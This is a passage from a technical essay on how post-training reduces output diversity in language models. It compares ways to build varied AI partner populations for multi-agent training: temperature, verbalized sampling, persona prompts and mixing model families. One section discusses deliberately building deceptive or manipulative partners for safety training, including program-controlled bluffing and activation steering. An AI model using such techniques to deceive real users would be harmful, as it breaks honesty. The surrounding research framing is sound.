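Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity more than any other stage in both lineages that used it, and the loss was larger in Think, whose examples came from only two models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, and training on broader data recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. This suggests that narrow data is a cause, but Instruct's starting point differed as well as its data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse, which is a stronger claim than this comparison can support.

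Typicality bias could explain Instruct's loss of 23 points in preference tuning, and Think may have lost only 4 because it had little diversity left to lose. But the bias cannot explain the losses in supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies examples. It looks like a secondary cause, at least in Olmo 3.

Skipping the first two stages has a drawback despite RL-Zero's 93 percent, because the resulting models were much less reliable. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the problems in a school-math test on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think, so some of the variety in a base model is variety in its mistakes.

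Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones by measuring diversity among correct answers alone. In a test of following formatting instructions, 83 percent of the loss in diversity remained. In one programming test, less than 10 percent remained, so nearly all of the loss came from the model giving fewer wrong answers. Most users would welcome fewer wrong answers, but a population may need some partners that make mistakes. In Fictitious Co-Play, learners did much better when they had practiced with partly trained partners.

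Variety fell more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, Think's score for varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone skimming a few transcripts could easily overestimate the model's variety.

### Why the loss appears to be in the weights

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format might itself make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty reasoning section, so that they had to answer directly. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on the six tasks with the clearest right answers. Diversity mostly did not recover, and the largest gain, 0.046 on stories, was a small part of the earlier fall. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the loss lies in the weights and that changes at inference time cannot repair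 it alone.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) supports the first conclusion with a more direct test. The study added the difference between a Qwen2.5 model's tuned and base weights to the base model in steps, without changing the prompt. At each step, the model chose repeatedly among options with stated probabilities, and error was measured as the total variation distance between its choices and the target distribution. The error was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 1.25 times as much. Further pretraining on code, with no instruction data, did not increase the error.

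The evidence does not fully support the second conclusion, because removing the reasoning is only one way to change how a model is used. With a different prompt, the same weights may still produce answers that they almost never produce by default.

### Larger models

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that larger models write more varied stories only before post-training. This suggests that a larger post-trained model may not supply more varied partners. They compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Every model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". Another language model labeled each story with single words for eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name. The diversity score was the average entropy of these labels.

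Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models wrote less varied stories, so the gap between base and tuned models grew with size. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The only exception to the downward trend among tuned models was Llama 3, whose diversity stayed about level as size increased when it wrote several stories in one conversation.

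Springer and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the fine-tuning data, which is narrower than the pretraining corpus. In their training runs, models that fitted this data more closely were less diverse, and adding more examples reduced diversity further. Larger models fit the data better, which would explain the trend. Their remedy begins in pretraining, so it does not help someone working with existing models.

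All these experiments measured text or answers to questions, not play. A model's stories could be more or less varied than its bargaining. Hayler and colleagues did find that some models varied little in play, turning on the light in almost every draw, but they did not compare base models with tuned ones.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gives more direct evidence from matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick a side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. The models were told what probability to give each action. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason first, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 each chose the likelier action in all 3,840 replies. This is a severe lack of variety in this game, but the experiment had no base models for comparison, so it cannot show that post-training was the cause.

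### What temperature changes

Temperature is the usual setting for making a model's output more random. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws a token. It adds that token to the text and starts again. The temperature *T* divides the scores before the conversion:

$$p_T(a)=\frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}\ \propto\ p_1(a)^{1/T}.$$

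Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature sharpens them and a higher one flattens them. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, so it can exactly undo the sharpening in the example with two actions. If each action is a single token, temperature 3 takes the cube roots of 0.343 and 0.027, and scaling gives back 0.7 and 0.3.

It is no longer exact when a strategy takes several tokens to express. Suppose a base model opens a negotiation with a fair offer in one fixed wording with probability 0.4, or with a tough offer in one of three wordings with probability 0.2 each. Tough offers are more common, with a total probability of 0.6. Preference tuning with an exponent of 3 cubes the probability of each complete response, so the fair offer gets a weight of 0.4³ = 0.064 and each tough wording gets 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.024 in total. The fair offer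 is now more common, only because the tough offer was split among three wordings.

Say the first token settles whether the offer is fair or tough, and the second settles the wording. Temperature 3 acts on each token separately, with this result:

| | Fair offer | Tough offer, all wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tuned model, exponent 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Tuned model at temperature 3 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

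The fair offer is still more likely. Recovering the original balance would require taking the cube root of each complete response's probability, which token-by-token sampling does not do.

A high temperature also adds randomness to token choices that should be nearly certain. Suppose a sentence needs one particular token, which has probability 0.999, while 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. At temperature 3, the probability of drawing the right token falls to about 0.7 percent. Raising the temperature would therefore turn the partner's messages into gibberish long before it made the partner's strategies varied.

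Actual models can be far more concentrated than these examples. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B, so it was using the stated probabilities to pick the likelier option. On some of their tests, the scores of the top two options differed by 14 or more. A difference of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one, and restoring 70/30 would take a temperature near 17. The API allows a temperature of at most 2, where the odds are still about 1,100 to one.

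In *Do Language Models Mix?*, a higher temperature made Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme, but it did not bring any open-weight model to the stated probabilities. When models were shown their past choices and the target was an even split, five came close to it, but they switched actions in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, while a random player would switch about half the time. A learner could beat these models by expecting a switch, even though their overall frequencies are close to the target.

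### What repeated draws can add

Even a fairly concentrated model can take different paths in different episodes. A buyer may mention a deadline in one game and not in another, and the learner's reply to that remark changes the rest of the negotiation. But all the paths come from one policy, so there is still only one partner and the between-partner information is zero.

Some of this randomness can still substitute for a population. In the earlier example of population Y, nine partners always chose A and one always chose B. A single partner could produce the same mix of games by choosing A with probability 0.9 in the first round and then repeating its choice. A language model might behave like this if it stays consistent with its own earlier messages. The learner would then practice observing its partner and adapting, which it can't do with a partner that draws afresh in every round, as in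 population X.

The useful kind of randomness comes early in the episode and then persists. Mode collapse is a serious obstacle because the first draw nearly always comes out the same way. An experimenter can check for persistence by testing whether a model's first choice predicts its later ones in games where the learner behaves identically.

### An experiment with a noisier simulator

One training experiment suggests that ordinary sampling noise helps a learner. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer service requests, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The simulated customer's temperature was 0.1 in one run, which made it nearly deterministic, and 1.0 in the other. They then tested both learners on τ²-Bench, a set of service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer in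 some tests and GPT-4.1 in the others.

The learner with the near-deterministic customer earned more reward during training, and earned it sooner. Its test scores stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2, but with GPT-4.1 they rose and then declined. The decline was steepest in the shop tasks, where scores peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps. The learner with the noisier customer earned less during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first learner's. The first learner had apparently adapted to quirks of one simulator that GPT-4.1 does not share, a problem called simulator collapse.

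This result is compatible with the claim that noise adds no new partner. At temperature 0.1, the customer phrases a request in nearly the same way each time, so a learner can depend on a particular phrase or a trick that draws out a helpful hint. At temperature 1.0, the same customer also uses its less common phrasings, and the trick works less reliably. The learner meets more situations, but they all come from the same customer. Noise can therefore stop a learner from depending on such phrases and tricks without teaching it to deal with a customer who wants something different or bargains in another way.

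The experiment may also be stronger evidence that removing noise hurts than that adding it helps, because temperature 1.0 is the model's own distribution and Zeng and colleagues did not test anything higher. Their evidence is one set of training curves with one unfamiliar simulator, so chance differences between the two runs could explain part of the gap. They call temperature "an initial step" and suggest adding other models, personas and imperfect user behavior.

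A population could also include the same model at several temperatures. These count as different partners, and the learner would meet both steady and erratic versions of the same customer. Their most likely choice at each step would still be the same, so this would probably add few strategies.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' own remedy changes what the prompt asks for. A prompt that asks for one joke gets the most typical joke. A prompt that asks for five jokes with their probabilities gets the most typical *list*, and a typical list contains several different jokes. Their method, *Verbalized Sampling*, appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. For a partner in a game, it could work like this:

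1. The prompt describes the situation and asks for several possible responses, often five, each with a probability.
2. A program reads the list and, if necessary, scales the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The program draws one response with an ordinary random-number generator, either in proportion to the probabilities or with equal chances.
4. The partner uses that response, and the program discards the rest.

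For example, a bicycle buyer that always opens at $40 might list $40, $50 and $60 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program would then open at $40 in about half the games. The prompt can also ask only for responses with probabilities below some limit, such as 0.10. Lower limits produced more diverse writing in the tests.

The method needs no training and no access to the model's weights or scores. Its main drawback is the extra text, since the partner writes five responses and uses one. Smaller models also sometimes write worse responses when they produce the list.

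In creative writing, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. The larger models tested gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as the smaller ones. With Tulu 3 after preference tuning, verbalized sampling kept 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8 percent for direct prompting. This is the clearest evidence that a method applied at the time of use can recover some of the lost diversity. But a third of the base model's diversity was still missing, and the test was on poems.

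It isn't clear how much the probabilities contribute. People compared pairs of outputs and rated how different they were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Asking directly | Asking for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list alone gave nearly all the improvement, but for poems and stories, adding probabilities mattered more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is less favorable to the method. It tested models on simple questions with many right answers and measured the share of those answers each prompt produced. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.8 percent, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 percent.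 If the aim is only to collect different strategies, a plain list may work just as well.

The experiment closest to a test of play simulated conversations in which one person urges another to donate to a charity, with a language model as the potential donor and GPT-4.1 as the persuader. Verbalized sampling brought the amounts donated closer to those of real people than direct prompting did. GPT-4.1 as the donor did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations. The experiment measured what the simulated donors did as well as how they spoke, but it does not show whether they would be useful partners for a learner.

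The donor drew a new response at every turn. In a partner population, it may be better to ask the model for a list of strategies at the start, draw one, and keep it in the partner's instructions for the whole episode. Each strategy defines a separate partner because it changes the prompt. Drawing again at each turn could produce a buyer that holds firm in one message and gives in for no reason in the next.

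### Whether stated probabilities match behavior

The probabilities a model states are a poor guide to what it will do if asked directly. GPT-4o could describe the 70/30 split correctly but chose A every time. Across five such tasks, Jang and colleagues found an average error of 0.03 when the model described the distribution and 0.43 to 0.52 when it had to choose one answer at a time, however they worded the request. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a growing body of work with similar findings. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompts had already stated the target, so the model could describe the distribution by repeating it.

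Jang and colleagues' test with 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the model had to estimate the answers. Its descriptions differed from the real survey results by an average of 0.22 in total variation distance, which is a substantial error but much smaller than the 0.46 from pooling the answers of 100 simulated respondents.

Stated probabilities may also reflect the pretraining data. When Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave a probability for each, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. This is some evidence that verbalized sampling recovers part of the base distribution. State names are an easy case, though, because the model has seen them many times. A corpus contains no comparable count of how often people use a particular strategy in a newly invented game.

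An outside random draw makes the first choice match the stated probabilities, whatever the model would have done alone. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, models that could call a random-number generator used it in nearly every decision. Across 960 decisions with unequal probabilities, three frontier models chose the less likely action 179, 178 and 168 times, where exact play would average 166. The stated probabilities can still be wrong, and the draw does not correct them.

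A partner also has to keep following its strategy after the strategy is drawn. In matching pennies, the drawn action is the whole move, but a negotiation takes many messages, and a tuned model playing a buyer told to hold firm at $55 may drift back to its usual compromise. An experimenter should therefore compare the partners' later offers as well as their opening ones before counting each strategy on the list as a different partner.

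## Persona prompts for one model

A persona prompt gives a model a character, a background or a style of play. Fifty such prompts, each a few lines long, nominally turn one model into fifty partners. Hayler and colleagues found that small changes of wording altered how models played Cat & Dog, so a prompt can affect actions. It is harder to write one that changes a specific action in the intended direction.

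### From a description to a tested partner

It makes sense to start by choosing which behavior should vary, because the learner only has to adapt to differences that call for different responses. In the bicycle sale, buyers could differ in the most they will pay, how quickly they raise their offers, and whether they tell the truth about their budgets. A buyer's age or hobbies matter only if they affect one of these behaviors.

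The experimenter can then describe the buyer in several ways, which leave more or less for the model to work out.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | You are a 52-year-old nurse with two children. | How such a person would bargain |
| Personality trait | You are cautious and distrust salespeople. | What caution means for offers and prices |
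| Concrete goal | Pay as little as possible, even if you may lose the bicycle. | Which offers serve the goal |
| Decision rule | Open at $40, add $5 after each price cut, and leave if the final price is above $70. | Little more than the wording |

Decision rules restrict the model's default behavior the most, but the experimenter has to invent every strategy, which gives up much of the benefit of using a language model. Rules that involve chance, such as bluffing in one game out of three, also need a random draw made outside the model, because models given probabilities tend to choose the most likely action every time.

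The experimenter tests the prompts by running every persona and an unprompted control copy of the model on the same matched histories, then comparing each persona's behavior with both its instruction and the control. If the unprompted buyer already walks away from 95 percent of prices above $70, a persona told to do so will follow its instruction almost perfectly but add almost nothing to the population. A persona can also play very differently from the control without following its prompt. It may still be a useful partner, but its label would be misleading.

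### Opposite instructions, similar moves

In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) ran much of this procedure on Ludo, a race game in which each player moves four pieces around a board by rolling dice. Landing on an opponent's piece captures it, sending it back to the start, unless it is on a safe square. The benchmark has 480 prepared boards, most of which pose a particular choice, such as capturing a piece or moving to safety.

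Six models received each board without a persona and with each of four personas. The aggressive persona instructed the model to capture whenever possible, the greedy one to bring its own pieces home, and the safe one to avoid risk and seek safe squares. The unforgiving persona instructed the model to retaliate if an opponent had captured one of its pieces.

Jain and Kumar scored how well play matched each persona, with 1 as a perfect match. Most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5. The greedy persona had the strongest effects, including a score of 0.83 with Qwen-Plus, and Jain and Kumar suggest that a concrete goal works better than a general style. This result is less impressive because Qwen-Plus made similar choices in the control, which had no persona. When it could either finish a piece or capture one, it finished a piece 88 percent of the time with the greedy persona and 80 percent in the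 control.

The highest score, 0.93 for Qwen-2.5-7B with the aggressive persona, is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. Given a choice between capturing and finishing, that model captured only 14 percent of the time. Without a persona, it also made illegal moves, which the behavioral rates exclude, on about 40 percent of boards.

The next table shows how often each model captured a piece, in percent, when the alternative was a safe square.

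| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Greedy | Safe | Unforgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 42 | 15 | 53 | 40 | 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 71 | 80 | 63 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10 | 20 | 23 | 15 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66 | 84 | 75 | 88 | 72 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 29 | 19 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 17 |

Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to play safely raised its capture rate from 66 to 88 percent. Telling Qwen-Plus to attack lowered its rate from 42 to 15 percent, and the same instruction also lowered the rates of Llama-4-Scout and Gemma. In five of the six models, the aggressive and safe personas had capture rates within 10 points of each other, though the two should be opposites. In the sixth, Qwen-Plus, the safe persona captured more often.

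In four of the models, all four personas moved the capture rate in the same direction, regardless of their instructions. Having any persona may have mattered more than its content. A second control would test this with a persona unrelated to the game, such as a keen gardener. If a model captures as often with the gardener persona as with the aggressive one, the instruction to attack probably had no effect of its own.

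Each kind of choice had only 40 boards, so one board changes a rate by about 2.5 percentage points. Haiku's rise comes to about nine boards, but many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Some of the play made little sense even without a persona. DeepSeek-Chat moved to a safe square on only 12 percent of boards where it had no competing capture or move toward home, but on 90 percent of boards where it could have captured a piece instead. A preference for safety doesn't explain this. The prompt left out the list of legal moves, so the models had to work out from the piece positions where each move would lead, and they may often have got it wrong. A model that can't identify the safe move can't follow an instruction to play safely. For a partner population, it would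 be better for the prompt to list the legal moves and describe what each one does.

Personas did make a large difference in one case. When Qwen-Plus had to choose between capturing and finishing a piece, its capture rate was 20 percent with no persona, 93 percent with the aggressive one and 12 percent with the greedy one. Both of those prompts rank the two options, and the model followed the ranking. The other two prompts don't mention finishing, and they raised the capture rate to about 60 percent. The increase was a mistake for the unforgiving persona, since nothing in the prompt indicated that anyone had captured its pieces.

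Based on average capture rates alone, the between-partner information across Qwen-Plus's five prompts is about 0.29 bits, or 1.2 effective partners out of a maximum of two. The true value could be higher, because two personas with the same rate may capture on different boards. DeepSeek-Chat captured on every one of these boards with all five prompts, so its prompts produced only one effective partner for this choice.

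### Personas copied from real people

Demographic descriptions leave the most for the model to fill in. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models given such descriptions with the people described. In the main experiment, 301 people in the United States and 16 models answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a color. Each model answered every question 50 times. In the picking version, any valid answer would do. In the coordination version, two players won by giving the same answer, and in the divergence version, they won by giving different ones.

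The measure was the agreement rate, the probability that two independent players give the same answer. If the players give answer *r* with probabilities *p*<sub>r</sub> and *q*<sub>r</sub>, it is

$$A=\sum_r p_r\,q_r .$$

The average rates over all questions were:

| Version | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 53% |
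| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Models agreed more often when agreement was rewarded and less often when it was penalized. They were better than people at matching and much worse at differing. In the divergence version, they often reasoned sensibly in writing that they should name something obscure, but they tended to name the same obscure things. Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up 16.6 percent of the cities in that version. A prompt that asks a partner to play unconventionally could fail in the same way, by producing much the same unconventional play every time.

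Ballestero and colleagues then drew 50 of the human participants at random and wrote a persona for each from their age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. They gave these personas to the 14 models that were still available. Agreement rates moved toward the human ones, so the personas added variety, but the models still did significantly worse than people when differing was rewarded. When different models played each other, the personas did not improve divergence and made coordination worse.

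The persona prompts also told the model that the other player was a person. Telling the model this had little effect in a separate test, so the personas probably caused the added variety. That variety could be differences between personas or randomness within each one. The data can't separate the two because each persona answered each question only once in each version. Asking each persona the same question 20 times would separate them.

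The models could produce alternatives. When they first listed up to 100 valid answers and then had to pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12 percent. The models still chose the answer themselves, so drawing from the list with a random-number generator, as verbalized sampling does, should reduce agreement further.

### Turning a personality into a strategy

Personality prompts have worked better when something translates the personality into choices. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) tested this with PERIL, a world-conquest game loosely based on Risk. They took 175,000 short character descriptions from a public collection and had a language model rate each one on features such as strategic thinking, military expertise and willingness to take risks. An algorithm then picked 50 that varied as much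 as possible on those ratings.

Before the game, the language model set a weight from 0 to 100 for each of several dozen rules of thumb, such as attacking the strongest player or attacking only with twice the enemy's forces. During the game, a separate program chose the moves. It gave each legal move points according to the weights and drew one at random, favoring moves with more points.

There were two ways to set the weights. In the direct method, the model read the persona and the rules of thumb and wrote down the weights. In the other, it answered a questionnaire in character, rating how well statements such as "I deserve special treatment" described it. Each answer raised some weights and lowered others according to a key the model did not see.

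With GPT-4o and the questionnaire method, more strategic personas tended to play better. The correlation between a persona's rating for strategic thinking and its final skill rating was 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in another, compared with 0.08 and 0.05 for the direct method. A geopolitical strategist came first, a person with a fear of throwing things away came fifth, and a giggling young child came last. The pattern was broadly similar for Mistral and Llama 4 models but weaker for Llama 3.

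Licato and colleagues conclude that persona prompting alone may not lead to substantially different decisions. However, the players' rankings in the two direct-method tournaments had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questionnaire. The rankings would not have repeated if the direct prompts had produced interchangeable players, so the players seem to have differed reliably in strength, though not in ways the persona ratings predicted. Chance may have produced some of those differences when GPT-4o wrote the weights, so a better test would generate several sets of weights for each persona and check whether they resemble one another.

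For a partner population, the questionnaire's main advantage is that the labels correspond to how partners behave, so an experimenter who wants a cautious partner has a better chance of getting one. The drawback is that someone has to write the rules of thumb and the key for each new game, which is close to writing decision rules by hand.

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, left the decisions to the language model and still found some differences. In each round of their game, two players talk and then secretly choose to split or steal. Each player gets 3 points if both split and 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Four open models each played 20 personas at two temperatures, with one 15-round game for each combination. Their opponent was always GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt.

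The personas combined a name, an age and a job with a disposition. One was a car salesman who always thought of his own financial gain, and another was a teacher who always kept her word. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently. Self-interested and analytical ones stole more often from an opponent who split, although the analytical group had only two members. These differences are in the expected direction, which is better than most of the Ludo results. Dispositions like these imply a good deal about how a character would treat a partner, so the prompt leaves less for the model to infer.

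The effect was small compared with the models' general tendency to cooperate. Both players split in about 74 percent of the 2,400 rounds, and this was the most common outcome in every group of personas. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, split in every round of most games. The study included no games without a persona, so it can't show how far each persona moved its model from its default behavior.

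These results may understate the differences between personas, because Leon and colleagues labeled a player "Always Split" if it split in all 15 rounds. Against an opponent that never steals, that label would fit both a partner that always splits and one that splits until its opponent steals, then steals for the rest of the game. A learner that steals in every round earns 75 points against the first partner but only 19 against the second, while one that splits in every round earns 45 against either. Researchers could distinguish the two partners by giving both the same history, in which the other player has just stolen, and comparing their next moves.

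### Hostile and deceptive partners

Safety training requires some partners that lie to the learner, manipulate it or pursue their own interests at its expense. Post-training discourages this behavior by teaching models to be honest and helpful, so a model prompted to play such a partner may refuse the role or play it badly.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models play characters at four moral levels. They told 18 model versions that they were expert actors and had them play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each level. A language model read each performance and took off points for anything out of character. The average scores were 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Almost three quarters of the decline came between the flawed and the egoistic characters. Models therefore seem to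 start having trouble with ordinary selfishness, which even an otherwise harmless bargaining partner needs.

The typical failure was replacing manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her insult him and give away the location of a key he wanted, and the two were soon shouting at each other. A learner that practices with villains like this could learn to refuse anyone who is rude but still give the password to someone who lies politely.

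The evidence on particular traits is mixed. Among villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters lost the most points, with average penalties of 3.52 to 3.55. The paper's summary also lists manipulation among the hardest traits, but manipulative villains averaged only 3.39. Loyal characters had penalties of 3.42 or more at every moral level. The scoring formula adds 0.15 points for each turn a character speaks, to make up for the extra chances of error. Four more turns would add 0.6 points, which is about the size of the gap between heroes and villains, so differences in how much the characters spoke could account for part of that gap.

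Yi and colleagues blame safety training. Their explanation is plausible, and Claude models, which they describe as strongly aligned, ranked in the lower half for villains. But the experiment did not compare models before and after safety training, and the lowest score went to Qwen3-Max. Turning on the models' written reasoning did not help.

The scores rate only text, so a model that writes an unconvincing villain might still cheat effectively in a game. The games above give some evidence against this. Self-interested personas in Split or Steal still split more than half the time, and when choosing between a capture and a safe square, half the Ludo models captured less often if told to be aggressive.

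An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by having the surrounding program make the hostile decision instead of the model. In the bicycle sale, the prompt could tell the model that it has $55 to spend while the program accepts any price up to $90. The partner would then be bluffing about its budget, even though the model's claims match its prompt. In Split or Steal, the program could steal in the last round while the model, which hasn't been told this, promises to split. These methods only cover deceptions that the experimenter has planned. Producing a partner that notices a learner's weakness and improvises a way to exploit it may require changing the model's weights or steering its internal activations.

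### Keeping a persona over a long episode

A model that follows its persona in an initial test may still drift back to its usual behavior during a long episode. As the transcript grows, the model may respond less to the fixed prompt and more to recent messages, including its own.

In the Ludo study, models without a persona sometimes changed their move on an identical board after reading that an opponent had captured one of their pieces earlier. Qwen-Plus did so 33 percent of the time, DeepSeek-Chat 20 percent, and the other four models 6 percent or less. A long negotiation contains many more remarks that could shift a partner's play.

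A character can also drift toward behavior that isn't the model's default. In the scene with the queen, GLM-4.6 gave the best performance, but its queen became reckless late in the exchange. Claude's queen moved toward rage, which is unusual for Claude when unprompted. Checking only whether a partner has become too polite would miss these changes.

The Split or Steal games were long enough to show a persona fading, but Leon and colleagues report cooperation rates over whole games. An average of 80 percent cooperation could come from steady play or from a selfish character that turned cooperative halfway through. Separate rates for early and late rounds would be more informative, but a change between them wouldn't prove that the persona had faded, because a partner that stops cooperating after a betrayal may still be following its persona.

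Matched histories also solve this problem. The experimenter saves transcripts that stop at different rounds and gives each one to the model with and without the persona prompt. The gap at each round is the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities, averaged over the transcripts that stop at that round.

Suppose a buyer told to be stubborn rejects a price of $65 in 90 percent of samples at the start, and the unprompted model rejects it in 30 percent, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the stubborn buyer's rate falls to 45 percent by round ten and the unprompted model's stays at 30, the gap is 15 points, and the persona has lost three quarters of its effect.

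The gap can also shrink because the control has changed. If the transcript contains nine stubborn messages, the model may continue in the same style without the persona prompt and reject 85 percent of offers. The persona has not faded in that case, because the earlier messages are enough to sustain it. Checking both rates as well as the gap shows whether the persona has faded or the control has changed.

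Repeating the persona prompt before every decision is an easy remedy for drift and worth testing, but keeping the strategy outside the model is more reliable. In PERIL, a program applied the same weights throughout the game, so the players could not drift from their strategy, but they could not adjust it either. For a buyer, a reasonable compromise is to have a program enforce the most the buyer will pay and leave the rest of the bargaining to the model.

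## Different model families and checkpoints

Adding a second model to a population makes partners differ in their weights as well as their instructions. A model family is a series of models from one developer, such as Claude, Gemini or Qwen, that usually share much of their training. Two families may have been pretrained on different text, and post-training may have rewarded firmness in one and agreement in the other. They may also differ in their skill at the game and in how they use tools. For example, one may run a calculation before each offer while the other guesses.

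There are also reasons to expect model families to be alike. Developers collect much of their pretraining data from the same public web and train models on one another's outputs, as with the Olmo 3 models trained on answers from QwQ, DeepSeek and GPT. If raters everywhere prefer typical text, preference tuning will push every family toward typical answers. It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models made errors in the same direction on questions about writing systems. The paper attributes this to shared training data, but similar post-training could have the same effect.

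### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, and report 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times at temperature 1.0. The researchers embedded the answers and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For answers from one model to the same request, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so changing the model often made only a small difference.

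They also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would have been one if every model had its own distinct answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the original study's baseline, which was the similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between random pairs of answers to different requests. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Much of the similarity between models could therefore come from the request.

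Some of the effect remains under this stricter baseline. Between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The count of eight models is also less striking because 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison.

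Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled the content of metaphors about time, which doesn't require embeddings. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, as did 90.2 percent of the original study's answers from 43 open-weight models. People often use this metaphor too, so the result may reflect human writing rather than a defect in the models, but a partner population needs variety whatever the reason it is missing.

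The strongest prompt for originality told each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Within models, it raised the answers' effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions their vectors spread in, by 66 percent. The effective rank of the models' average answers rose by only 26 percent, and another measure showed no clear rise. The prompt mostly made each model more varied, which helps a population less than making the models differ from one another.

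### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models will agree on many test questions simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used existing results from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
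|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Pairs of models from the same developer agreed more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a developer. Raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation raised agreement by about 5.5 points. Choosing only the best model from each developer is therefore a poor way to get independent partners.

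Models from different developers can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair from 0, for agreement at the expected rate, to 1, for maximum agreement. The average was about 0.14, well below what the leaderboard comparison might suggest. This may still overstate agreement on wrong answers, because the score also rises when two models find the same questions hard.

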